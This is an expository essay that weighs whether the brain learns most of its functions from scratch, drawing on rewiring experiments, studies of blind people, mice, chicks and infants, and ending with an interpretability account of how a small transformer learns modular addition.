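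Byrnes gives four reasons for his claim. He gives the most weight to the fact that he has assumed it for years and could still explain a wide range of facts about the brain. That is a reasonable motive for him to pursue the hypothesis, but weak evidence for anyone else, because he judged the explanations himself. His second reason is that some researchers attribute newborns' movements mainly to regions below the cortex. He admits that this evidence is hard to interpret, partly because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

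The third reason concerns granule cells, very small neurons that seem to mix incoming signals in many combinations. The next layer of neurons can then learn which combinations are useful. Byrnes thinks the fine detail of this mixing is random. If so, the neurons that receive a granule cell's output have to learn what it means, because they can't have inherited that knowledge.

Byrnes doubts that the genome could specify the inputs of the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. This repeats the counting argument, which excludes only arbitrary wiring. Fruit flies provide better evidence, because genetically identical flies have different connections in the corresponding part of the brain. He isn't sure that the same is true of vertebrates, and only some areas of the cortex have the relevant layer of granule cells.

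### The argument from uniformity

The fourth reason is a 1978 proposal by the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle that every area of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, performs the same basic operation. In his view, an area is visual because it receives signals that began in the eyes, and an area is motor because its output goes to the muscles. He based the proposal on the anatomy of the neocortex, whose layers and vertical columns of connected neurons look much alike from one area to the next.

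Byrnes takes the cortex's uniformity as evidence that it learns. Areas of the adult cortex do many different things, and if they all run roughly the same procedure, something else must explain the differences. Learning can explain them, because one learning procedure produces different skills from different data. For example, engineers have trained the same type of artificial network, the transformer, to produce text, images, music and commands for robots. Byrnes can't see how areas that shared a procedure but did not learn could end up with such different abilities.

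This inference is plausible but not conclusive. A fixed operation, such as detecting sudden changes, could be useful for both sight and hearing without any learning. It is much harder to imagine one that would be equally useful for grammar and for moving a hand.

The anatomy is also less uniform than the slogan implies. Some parts of the cortex have three layers, most have six, and the primary visual cortex of primates has more. Layer thickness and neuron shape vary too, and Byrnes cites a 2016 map that divides the human cortex into 180 areas. He treats such differences as settings of one algorithm. His evidence is that three-layered cortex changes gradually into six-layered cortex, and the tissue works at every stage. Two unrelated computer programs would have no such series of working intermediates. But functions could still differ sharply between areas even if the anatomy changes gradually,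 so a stronger test is to change an area's input and see what the area does.

### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through separate relay stations in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, Schneider first showed in newborn hamsters that damage to one of the retina's normal targets makes retinal fibres grow into other relays. Frost, working with hamsters, and Mriganka Sur, working with ferrets, then also cut the fibres that normally carry sound or touch signals to the thalamus. Retinal fibres grew into the relay that had lost its input.

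Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*) performed this surgery on ferrets one day after birth, before the fibres from the thalamus had entered the cortex. The surgery left the path from the auditory relay to the auditory cortex in place, but that path now carried signals from the eyes. The animals then grew to adulthood.

In normal primary visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle, such as vertical or diagonal. Neighbouring neurons usually respond to similar angles, and patches for all the angles meet at some points like the blades of a pinwheel. The researchers showed the ferrets striped patterns at various angles and measured changes in the light reflected from the cortex to see which parts were active. They also recorded from single neurons.

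The rewired auditory cortex responded to angles as selectively as normal visual cortex does. The same method detected no visual response in the primary auditory cortex of two normal ferrets. However, the neurons in the rewired cortex were arranged more crudely than those in normal visual cortex, with larger patches, less regular spacing and a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre.

| Measurement | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
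|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | – |
| Patches of neurons connected to one injection site | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Area those neurons cover, in millimetres | 4.8 × 1.7 | 4.0 × 2.9 | 3.2 × 2.4 |

The second and third rows show connections within the cortex, which the surgery did not touch. The researchers injected a tracer at one site to find the neurons that connect to it. In rewired animals, these neurons formed as many patches as in visual cortex and lay along the same axis, although the patches were larger. Visual input had therefore changed the wiring within the cortex. A fixed operation applied to new signals would not explain this change.

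In a related experiment, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that the rewired cortex contained a map of the visual field in place of its usual map of sound frequency (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*). The visual map needs two dimensions rather than one. Pallas, Littman and Moore found that rewiring also changed the connections between the two hemispheres (*Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, 1999).

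Laurie von Melchner, Sandra Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could use this cortex to see. They rewired one hemisphere and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. When they showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered, the ferrets responded as they did to lights elsewhere. Destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made no significant difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex abolished the response to light, so the animals had been relying on that cortex. The rewired pathway also let them tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though with less acuity than the normal pathway allows.

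The poorer vision may be due at least partly to the input auditory cortex received, rather than to a lesser ability to learn to see. Sharma and colleagues note that most of this input came from a different class of retinal cell than the ones that supply normal visual cortex. Because the surgery changed both the quality of the input and its destination, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the shortfall.

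### The visual cortex of blind people

People born blind provide a test without surgery, because their visual cortex develops without images. It is active nonetheless. In *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review two sets of findings that seem to support different conclusions.

In the first set, areas keep their usual job but do it with other senses. An area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Areas that respond to seen faces or scenes can also respond to ones explored by touch. *Brain plasticity following sensory loss*, a journal editorial, describes a meta-analysis that similarly found that when blind people find their way by sound and touch, they use much the same pathways as sighted people. One explanation is that each area inherits connections and circuit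 properties that suit it to a kind of task, whichever sense supplies the information.

In the second set, blind people's visual cortex takes part in language, arithmetic and the control of attention. Its response to spoken sentences grows with their grammatical complexity, and blind people with stronger responses do better on grammar tasks. It is hard to see how grammar could be a visual task done without images. The rival explanation is that the cortex can take on many functions early in life, and that without visual input, visual cortex is influenced by its connections with the frontal and parietal lobes.

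Differences between blind people fit that explanation. The strength of the link between primary visual cortex and frontal areas varies more among them than among sighted people, remains stable over about two years, and is associated with years of education. Even so, the visual cortex retains much of its original layout. In people born without eyes, the connections between early visual areas still follow a map of the visual field.

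Brain scans show that an area is active, but not that the person needs it for the task. A difference in activity that seems to come from the type of task may instead come from its difficulty. Xiao and colleagues describe one experiment in which the same parts of blind people's visual cortex became more active when any task became harder. Those parts might be responding to effort rather than to grammar or numbers as such. But the experiment does not rule out specialised processing, because it compared easy tasks with hard ones and so tested only for effects of difficulty.

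### The case against reorganisation

In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reject the usual interpretation of all this work. They argue that the cortex never has the flexibility to take on unrelated functions, even early in development. They count a change as reorganisation only if an area receives a new kind of input, performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal brain, and uses the result in behaviour. In their view, most reported cases come from strengthening abilities and connections that were already there.

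One of their examples shows how a method of analysis can create the appearance of reorganisation. Researchers mapped the fingers in a person's cortex by labelling each spot with the finger that activated it most. They then numbed the index finger and drew the map again with the other four. The neighbouring fingers appeared to have taken over the index finger's territory. But when the researchers redrew the map from the scans taken before the numbing, leaving out the index finger, they got a statistically identical result, so the neighbours' signals had already been there. This undermines some famous claims about adult brains, though the universal learner view depends much more on what happens during development.

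Makin and Krakauer accept that the rewired ferrets used their auditory cortex to see. But they object that detecting a light doesn't require the cortex's new sensitivity to angles, so nobody has shown that the animals used that sensitivity. Telling fine stripes from coarse ones is harder than detecting a light, but it doesn't require a sense of angle either. They quote the original researchers' suggestion that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". On this reading, the auditory cortex performed its usual operations on visual input.

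That conclusion is much closer to Mountcastle's proposal than the title of Makin and Krakauer's paper suggests. If areas share a learning procedure, rerouting an area's input should change what it learns without changing the procedure, so the absence of a new basic computation would count in favour of uniformity. But Makin and Krakauer limit the similarity to areas with similar architecture, and say it is an open question what would have happened if the visual input had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. That experiment would be a much better test of whether the whole cortex shares one learning procedure.

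Studies of deaf cats also provide good evidence that cortical areas differ. In cats that are deaf from early in life, a higher auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds helps to locate visual targets instead. Temporarily switching off this area by cooling it almost eliminates the cat's ability to find visual targets on the side opposite the cooled area. In hearing cats, the same cooling impairs the ability to locate sounds but not visual targets. The area appears to specialise in location, whichever sense supplies the information. Cooling primary auditory cortex in the deaf cats has no effect on their vision.

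Primary auditory cortex became necessary for vision in the ferrets after surgeons routed signals from the eyes into its main input. Deafness, which only silences that input, did not have the same effect. An area apparently needs a rich supply of signals before it can take on a new function, and natural deafness doesn't provide one.

Makin and Krakauer argue that visual areas receive weak input from sound and touch even in sighted people, and that blindness strengthens this input. For example, sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch activate an area associated with seeing written words. Magnetic stimulation over the visual cortex doubled blind readers' errors in Braille, but its effects can spread to other areas. Some children who had cataracts removed at ages up to 12 could see something immediately and experienced visual illusions, which would be surprising if their visual cortex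 had switched to other functions.

Xiao and colleagues accept the three criteria as reasonable for reorganisation in a strict sense, but they doubt that amplified sounds and touches can explain why visual cortex responds to the difficulty and content of language and arithmetic. They still use "reorganisation" for the weaker claim that blindness changes when these areas become active and which other areas they work with. They don't claim that anyone has conclusively demonstrated a new computation, so it remains unsettled whether visual cortex can learn grammar.

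### Fixed locations, early maps and lasting damage

Critics of the universal learner view also point to normal brains. Areas with the same function sit in similar places across people, and Makin and Krakauer say that the cortex's map of the body is largely in place by birth. If any patch of cortex could learn anything, one might expect these locations to vary more. But inherited wiring would produce the same regularity even in a general learner, because the optic pathway carries signals to the back of the brain in nearly everyone. Adults who read have an area for written words in much the same place, though evolution has had no time to prepare one for reading.

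A stronger objection comes from how the cortex develops. Differences in gene activity across the embryonic cortex begin to mark out areas before any sensory input arrives. Sharma and colleagues report that the alternating stripes of visual cortex that serve the left and right eyes can form without input from the retina. In other experiments, researchers closed a young animal's eyes alternately so that they never saw at the same time, and the two eyes still developed matching cortical maps of edge angles. These results suggest that some cortical maps start from an inherited layout.

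Sharma and colleagues answer that many of these experiments began after the maps had started to form, and that covering an eye only reduces its activity. Their surgery delivered a different pattern of activity from the start, and that pattern shaped the maps. Spontaneous activity in the nervous system could also train circuits before birth. Neither reply rules out the scaffold. If the scaffold guides useful behaviour before any activity has trained it, that part of the cortex does not learn from scratch by Byrnes's definition. It is part of the architecture that his definition allows if it only determines where signals go and how easily a pattern forms.

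The effects of brain damage are hard to reconcile with the view that any patch of cortex can do any job. According to Makin and Krakauer, most infants who have a stroke around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities, even though their remaining cortex has years to learn the lost functions. Language sometimes recovers well after damage to the left hemisphere, but it moves to the matching areas on the right, which already take part in language in healthy people.

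General learning is compatible with some of the losses after a stroke, because a stroke also destroys the long-distance connections that bring in data, and no learner does well without data. But the lost connections don't explain why language moves so reliably to the matching areas of the opposite hemisphere. That pattern suggests that connections or local properties limit what a region can take over.

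### A shared procedure with regional settings

The evidence best fits a shared learning procedure with regional settings, at least for the primary sensory areas. Images made neurons in auditory cortex as selective for angles as those in visual cortex, which would be very unlikely if auditory cortex had its own learning procedure designed for sound. A shared procedure with no regional settings would not explain why the higher auditory area in deaf cats keeps its specialisation in location, or why maps form in visual cortex without input from the eyes.

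The case for the rest of the cortex is weaker. It depends mostly on similar anatomy and on the use of visual cortex for language in blind people, for which there is more evidence from scans than from experiments that could show cause and effect. The rerouting experiments didn't test the striatum or the cerebellum, so they don't directly support Byrnes's figure of 90%. They also don't identify the learning rule.

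Regional settings could favour particular tasks. For example, an inherited connection between one patch of visual cortex and the language areas might be enough to determine where reading develops, without any inherited knowledge of letters.

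## What brains contain before experience

Some researchers think evolution supplies part of the knowledge behind a skill, as well as the connections that determine where in the brain it develops. They cite what animals can do, and what their neurons respond to, before the animals have a chance to learn.

### Behaviour without practice

A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt from the start. Zador uses these examples to argue that much behaviour must be innate, because even an excellent learning procedure would have too little data in so short a time. A colt moves its legs in the womb but can't practise standing there.

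Burrowing mice are easier to study, because researchers can breed them, swap their parents and measure the result. Hoekstra and Robinson (2022) compare two closely related species in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*. The oldfield mouse digs an entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that rises but stops short of the surface. In the laboratory its burrows average 40 centimetres, half of which is the entrance tunnel. The deer mouse digs an entrance tunnel of about 7 centimetres and no escape tunnel.

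Laboratory-born mice that have never touched soil or watched another mouse dig still dig the type of burrow typical of their species. Oldfield mice do this even when raised by deer mice. They start before weaning, and their first burrows are small versions of adult burrows. In *Evolution and genetics of precocious burrowing behavior in Peromyscus mice*, Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017) found that oldfield mice dug burrows at 17 days old, ten days earlier than deer mice.

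Deer mice and oldfield mice can interbreed, and their hybrid offspring dig like oldfield mice. When researchers crossed these hybrids with deer mice, burrow lengths in the next generation ranged from one species' length to the other's, as expected if several genes each contribute. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* attributes the differences in burrowing to only a handful of genetic locations, with separate ones affecting how long the entrance tunnel is and whether there is an escape tunnel.

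A few genetic changes can alter the shape of a burrow, but only in an animal that already digs. All mice in this genus dig with the same rhythmic movements of the head and limbs. In a preprint of the study, Metz (2017) reports that a stretch of DNA linked to long adult tunnels also predicts how early young hybrids start to dig, and suggests that the genes may act on the drive to dig. A stronger drive could produce a longer tunnel without any inherited plan for one, but it is harder to see how it could produce an escape tunnel that stops below the surface.

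Differences between wild populations are not always inherited. Hoekstra and Robinson mention that island and mainland deer mice differ in aggression, but that their offspring show no inherited difference when raised in the same laboratory.

The burrows are good evidence that mice have some innate task-specific structure. The breeding experiments don't identify the circuits responsible, which could be in the brainstem and hypothalamus, where Byrnes already expects innate behaviour to originate. Evidence that the cortex also starts life with knowledge would be a stronger objection to the universal learner view.

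### Core knowledge in infants

Human babies can do very little at birth, so psychologists infer what they know mostly from where they look. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks that infants have a few innate systems, each for one kind of thing, and that later learning builds on them. She calls these systems core knowledge. In 2007, she and Katherine Kinzler named four, for objects, agents, number and geometry, and a possible fifth for social partners. The object system represents objects as holding together, moving along continuous paths and affecting each other only by touch. The proposed systems are task-specific but broad, and far fewer than the hundreds of modules that, according to Buller, evolutionary psychologists propose.

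Researchers usually test what infants expect by measuring how long they look, because infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. In a well-known 1992 experiment, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll on a small stage. A screen then hid the doll, a hand added a second doll behind the screen, and the screen dropped to reveal either one doll or two. The infants looked longer when there was only one doll, as if they had expected two.

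Infants can look longer for other reasons. They sometimes prefer what is familiar, and these infants had seen a single doll at the start of each trial. By five months, they could also have learned from experience that objects don't vanish.

Tests on newborns avoid the second problem. In 2009 Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues played newborns sequences of 4 or 12 sounds while showing them pictures of shapes. The babies, who were about two days old, looked longer at pictures in which the number of shapes matched the number of sounds. They had almost no visual experience to learn this from, although they had heard sounds in the womb. But each experiment used only 16 babies.

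Small samples are a serious weakness of this field. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that nearly all the infants they tested reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had pushed it back down. When a consortium of 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 500 infants, about half chose the helper, as would be expected by chance. The experiment tested social judgement, so the failure to replicate it doesn't refute the findings about objects and number. But it shows that a striking result from one or two dozen infants needs a large replication before it deserves much confidence.

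### Chicks that have seen only one object

Newly hatched chicks allow much stricter control, because they can walk and see on their first day and an experimenter can decide everything they see. Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, hatches chicks in darkness and moves them to chambers where two walls are display screens. In one experiment, the screens showed each chick only one virtual object during its first week, and the object turned through a limited range of angles. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous moving thing they see, which biologists call imprinting. Wood could therefore test recognition by showing the familiar object on one wall and a new object on the other, and recording which one the chick stayed near. The chicks recognised their object from angles they had never seen, even when the new angle greatly changed its image.

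In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood tested whether a general learner could match the chicks without built-in knowledge of how solid objects look from different sides. They built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a simulated chick around in it and recorded what it would have seen. They then trained vision transformers on these images, without labels, to give similar internal descriptions to images that came close together in time. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate, with few built-in assumptions about images. Like the chicks, these networks learned to recognise the object from new angles.

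The chicks' success therefore doesn't require innate knowledge of objects, because a moving animal in a bare room collects more useful data than it appears to. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used labelled examples to read the answer out of the networks, whereas the chicks used their own knowledge to decide where to walk. The training objective also includes a built-in assumption that consecutive images probably show the same thing, although this is useful for almost any visual task.

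Other chick experiments are much harder to explain by learning. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred points that moved like the joints of a walking hen to points that didn't move like an animal, but they did not prefer a hen's walk to a cat's. They couldn't have learned how animals move in darkness, so they must have inherited some information about it, though it is too crude to distinguish a mother from a predator.

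### The pull of faces

Human newborns also appear to have a crude preference for face-like patterns. Within hours of birth, they turn their eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than a drawing with the same features scrambled. They also prefer patterns that don't look like faces but have more elements in the upper half, so the inherited rule may be little more specific than a preference for two dots above a third. Babies quickly learn the details of individual faces. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that a newborn's exposure to its mother's face predicts its preference for that face over another's.

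Researchers disagree about whether monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces. Yoichi Sugita raised Japanese macaques for several months without letting them see faces. *Face processing in animal models* reports that they preferred both monkey and human faces, and treats this preference as innate. Zador relies on the same claim. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) reject this reading in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. They note that Sugita's deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was statistically significant only in monkeys with normal experience. Because the study used so few animals, a non-significant difference is weak evidence either way.

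Arcaro and colleagues hand-reared three macaques that saw no faces except briefly during testing. The researchers wore welders' masks whenever they handled the monkeys. The monkeys had toys, moving furry surrogates and daily play, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. The researchers scanned the monkeys' brains while showing them pictures, and compared the scans with those of four monkeys that had grown up among other monkeys.

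| Measurement | Normally raised monkeys | Monkeys raised without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that respond more to faces than to objects | Four or five, in consistent places | Weak, variable or absent |
| Average size of the region that prefers hands | 202 cubic millimetres | 311 cubic millimetres |
| Areas that prefer bodies or scenes | Present | Present, in roughly the same places |
| Map of the visual field | Normal | Normal |
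| Where they looked in pictures with faces and hands | More at faces | More at hands |

The monkeys developed areas for every category they had seen often, but not for faces. Even after they saw faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys, according to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*.

Arcaro and colleagues question whether an evolved face area existed at birth and deteriorated without use, since nobody has found such an area at birth or a genetic marker for one. In ordinary macaques, face patches emerge gradually over the first five or six months. They add that an innate area that needs experience of faces to survive is very hard to distinguish from a learned one.

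Researchers found a map of the visual field in the brains of newborn macaques, including in the region that later responds to faces. They propose that the brain starts with this map and that experience then shapes it. Monkeys look directly at faces, so faces mostly activate the part of the map for central vision, whereas scenes fill the edges of the visual field. On this account, the activity strengthens synapses, much as in Hebb's rule, until each category has its own area in a predictable place. The inherited map and the animal's habits of looking determine where each area forms, and experience determines what it responds to.

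The experiment is weaker evidence against an inherited tendency to look at faces. The researchers didn't show the deprived monkeys pictures containing faces until the monkeys were 90 days old, to avoid giving them experience of faces. Human newborns follow faces with their eyes, but this habit weakens in the second month, and a similar habit in monkeys could have faded before the tests. *Face processing in animal models* cites work on three-week-old macaques raised without seeing faces that supports an early, coarse representation of faces. Even a short-lived tendency to look at faces could matter in normal life, by giving a baby examples while its visual system is forming.

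### Faces without sight

If central vision fully explains where the face area develops, people blind from birth should not have one in the usual place, because they have never looked directly at a face. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned 15 people who reported being blind since birth while they touched 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. The fusiform face area, a small region near the base of the skull that responds strongly to faces in sighted people, responded more to the faces than to the other objects. The response was about as strong as in sighted people who touched the same objects, according to MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*.

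The team also tested whether the area simply responds more to curved shapes, but it responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes. Correlations between its activity and activity elsewhere in the brain did predict its location. A model trained on these correlations in sighted people could locate the face response in blind people, and vice versa. Connections with the frontal and parietal lobes seemed to matter most. Nancy Kanwisher, the study's senior author, takes this as a sign that connections present at birth help determine what the area does.

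These findings fit with the monkey experiment better than the two titles suggest. Blind people lack visual experience of faces, but they hear voices and can touch their own face and other people's, so they have plenty of data from which to learn about faces, while the face-deprived monkeys had very little. Together, the two studies are evidence that central vision isn't the only thing that fixes the location, but neither demonstrates inherited knowledge of what a face is like.

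Further experiments with blind people support a role for senses other than sight. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) found that the visual cortex of 14 people born blind responds differently to sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (2022), Arbel, Heimler and Amedi trained blind adults to recognise faces that a device had converted into sound. The fusiform gyrus, which contains the face area, then responded more to those faces than to other categories converted in the same way.

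Sight may still be necessary for the area to become specific to faces. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* compared responses to touched faces, Braille and speech in 20 people born blind. In their left hemispheres, responses to faces and language overlapped, whereas in sighted people they are separate. The preprint suggests that this part of the cortex is innately predisposed for communication in general, rather than for faces in particular.

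### Connections that come before reading

The scans of blind adults can't show whether connections shaped the face area or the use of the area shaped its connections. Researchers can investigate this by studying reading, because children learn to read years after birth.

Neuroscientists scanned 14 children at age five, before any of them could read, and again at age eight, after all of them had learned. At eight, each child had an area in the left hemisphere that responded more to words than to faces, objects or scrambled words. At five, the same area had responded no more to letters than to faces or invented letters, while a nearby area already responded more strongly to faces.

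For 11 of the children, the team had also traced the nerve fibres at age five. They trained a model on ten of these children to predict how each small piece of cortex would later respond to words from its connections at five, then tested it on the eleventh, repeating this for every child. The predicted reading area was on average 1.3 millimetres from the real one. A child's connections at five also predicted the pattern of its later responses better than the average pattern from the other children did. The future reading area had stronger links to temporal and frontal regions of the left hemisphere than the face area did.

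Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, found a similar pattern in babies less than a week old. Activity in the future reading area was already more closely correlated with activity in language regions than activity in neighbouring visual areas was. These connections determine where the brain can link visual shapes to language, and the child acquires the specific links by learning to read. The face area could have developed in the same way, but it already preferred faces at age five, so this experiment can't establish whether its connections or that preference came first.

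### Selectivity in networks that have learned nothing

Artificial networks give us a reason for caution about treating neurons that respond to only one kind of thing as proof of an evolved circuit. Many would treat them as proof if neuroscientists found neurons in a newborn that responded only to faces, or only to groups of four things.

In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues showed pictures of dots to an untrained image-recognition network with random parameters. Some of its units, the artificial counterparts of neurons, responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports units that respond most strongly to faces. Each unit in such a network responds to a random combination of simple features, such as edges and spots. Among many thousands of units, some will by chance combine features that faces share and other objects lack. The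 untrained network also contained units selective for other objects, so it was not specially prepared for faces.

Selective neurons at birth could be a by-product of a layered visual system with roughly random connections. Natural selection presumably produced the layers, but it need not have acted on the neurons' selectivity.

This explanation is limited because a response is useless until something acts on it. Researchers can look for the units that respond to faces in the untrained network because they know which pictures contain faces. A newborn that turns its head towards a face needs a connection from the right neurons to the muscles of its eyes and neck, and random wiring is unlikely to provide one. The same is true of the chicks that walked towards dots moving like an animal. Behaviour at birth is therefore much better evidence of an evolved circuit than selective neurons are.

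Networks can also acquire a face module from training on other things. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from a network's training images. The network could still categorise faces and tell them apart without a significant deficit. It also had units selective for faces, although they were less specific than those in a network that had seen faces. The monkeys, by contrast, developed no normal face patches. They might still have had scattered neurons that preferred faces, which the brain scans would have missed because they detect only patches in which many neighbouring neurons share a preference.

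### Sequences before experience

The hippocampus also has some order before experience. Some of its neurons, called place cells, each fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Zador notes that rat pups have place cells the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, and that the cells come to respond to new spots whenever the animal enters a new environment. He concludes that the scaffolding for these maps of space is innate but the maps themselves are learned.

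Place cells fire in sequence as a mouse runs along a track. In 2011 George Dragoi and Susumu Tonegawa reported that some of these sequences had already occurred while the mouse was resting, before it had ever seen the track. They interpreted this to mean that the hippocampus has a stock of ready-made sequences and assigns them to experiences as they occur. Other researchers have looked for such sequences before a first run and found no more than chance would produce, so the effect remains disputed in adult animals.

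In 2025, Tjitse van der Molen, Tal Sharf and colleagues published recordings from human brain organoids, small clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells. Organoids have no eyes, ears or body, so this tissue had never had an experience. Its neurons still fired in repeatable bursts, in which some neurons kept a consistent order and others varied. The team found similar patterns in mouse organoids and in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in cortical neurons that had been separated and spread out in a dish. The sequences therefore seem to depend on how the tissue assembles itself as it grows.

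These sequences have no meaning, since nothing in an organoid refers to a place or an event. They could still help a general learner, because a network that already produces reliable sequences would only have to learn what each one stands for, without also having to build the order.

### Learning before birth

Spontaneous firing also makes it harder to say what counts as experience. Before a young mouse opens its eyes, waves of activity spread across its retinas and on to the visual parts of its brain. In 2021 Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues found that, for a short period before the eyes open, these waves tend to move across the retina in the same direction as the scene will when the mouse later runs forwards. When the researchers disrupted the waves, neurons in a visual part of the midbrain became less selective for the direction of motion.

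The mouse has seen nothing at that point, so its preparation for running is innate in the ordinary sense. But the same mechanism that later learns from real images could produce this preparation by learning from waves of activity generated by the retina. The inherited information about motion would then be in the circuit that produces the waves. If the circuit that receives them becomes useful only through this training, it learns from scratch by Byrnes's definition, even though the genome supplied the training data.

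## How general procedures can arise from many interacting parameters

A child who knows how to add can add two numbers she has never seen together. On the universal learner view, her genome contains no description of addition, and her synapses came to support it through many small changes. The view therefore requires an explanation of how small changes, none of them aimed at producing a rule, can result in a procedure that works on new cases. Artificial networks are the easiest place to look for one, because researchers can read every parameter and alter it to see what happens.

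### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains can do a great deal without finding simple rules. They think a brain has enough adjustable synapses to fit its experience directly, much as natural selection fits a species to its surroundings with no understanding of why the fit works. By their estimate, each cubic millimetre of cortex has about 300 million adjustable synapses. If an animal has that many parameters and a lot of varied experience, most new situations will lie between ones it has already met, and it can interpolate by blending what worked in those. Extrapolating beyond the range of its experience would require the rule that produced the experience.

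Hasson and colleagues used a sine wave, a curve that rises and falls regularly, to compare a flexible network with a simple formula. They trained a network with about 180,600 parameters on 10,000 points from the wave between −5 and 5 on the horizontal axis. The network predicted new points within that range almost perfectly but went badly wrong outside it, where a formula with one parameter would have got every point right. They then used a curve that followed the wave only in the middle and varied randomly on either side. When they trained the same network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, it fitted this curve too, while the formula would have failed. They think the world is more like the second curve, so a flexible learner with wide experience will usually do better than one that looks for simple rules.

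Face recognition is one of Hasson and colleagues' main examples. FaceNet, a network with 140 million parameters, learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people without being given a description of a face. It can tell apart people who weren't in those pictures. Hasson and colleagues expect the same network would do poorly with East Asian faces if it had learned only from Western ones, just as people do worse with faces from groups they rarely meet.

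A network needs more than a large number of parameters to learn a general procedure. In an experiment that Hasson and colleagues cite, researchers randomly shuffled the labels on a set of pictures. A network still learned to give almost every training picture its assigned label, but it couldn't label new pictures. The same network could when it was trained on the correct labels, because only those follow patterns that also hold for new pictures.

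Direct fit also needs dense and varied experience, an objective that rewards useful distinctions, and regularisation, which is pressure towards smoother or simpler solutions. Evolution could supply the objective and the regularisation. Hasson and colleagues accept that the genome may strongly constrain learning, but they see little need for inherited knowledge of particular subjects such as grammar or object permanence. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains object recognition in newly hatched chicks in the same way.

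Direct fit explains perception better than it explains mathematics. In TechTalks' *Artificial neural networks are more similar to the brain*, Hasson and Nastase concede that direct fit doesn't fully account for slow, deliberate thought. They give calculus as perhaps the best example of people learning a rule and applying it in new contexts. Addition is a simpler case of the same ability, and researchers have worked out in detail how one small network learned to do a version of it.

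### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, where the count starts again after twelve, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this on a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

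The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, which means it had memorised the answers. As training continued, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the same data. This delayed jump is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the parameters how the trained network adds two numbers, *a* and *b*:

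1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* goes to the angle *wa*, where *w* is the angle between one number and the next, and the network represents this point by its coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
2. It combines the two points to find the point at the sum of their angles. For this it uses two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
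3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

The circle takes care of the restart, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, where the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. Five o'clock is at 150 degrees, where the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The first identity gives (0 × −0.87) − (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the second gives (−1 × −0.87) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

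Two o'clock gets a score of 1, but one o'clock and three o'clock each get 0.87. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such near misses make a single circle imprecise. On a clock with 113 positions, they could score 0.998. The network separates the answers more clearly by running the same calculation on several circles, with different angles between neighbouring numbers, and adding up the scores. On the ordinary clock, a second circle with 150 degrees to the hour also gives two o'clock a score of 1, but it gives one and three o'clock −0.87. The combined score is then 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. With the five circles in Nanda and colleagues' network, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2 if all five counted equally.

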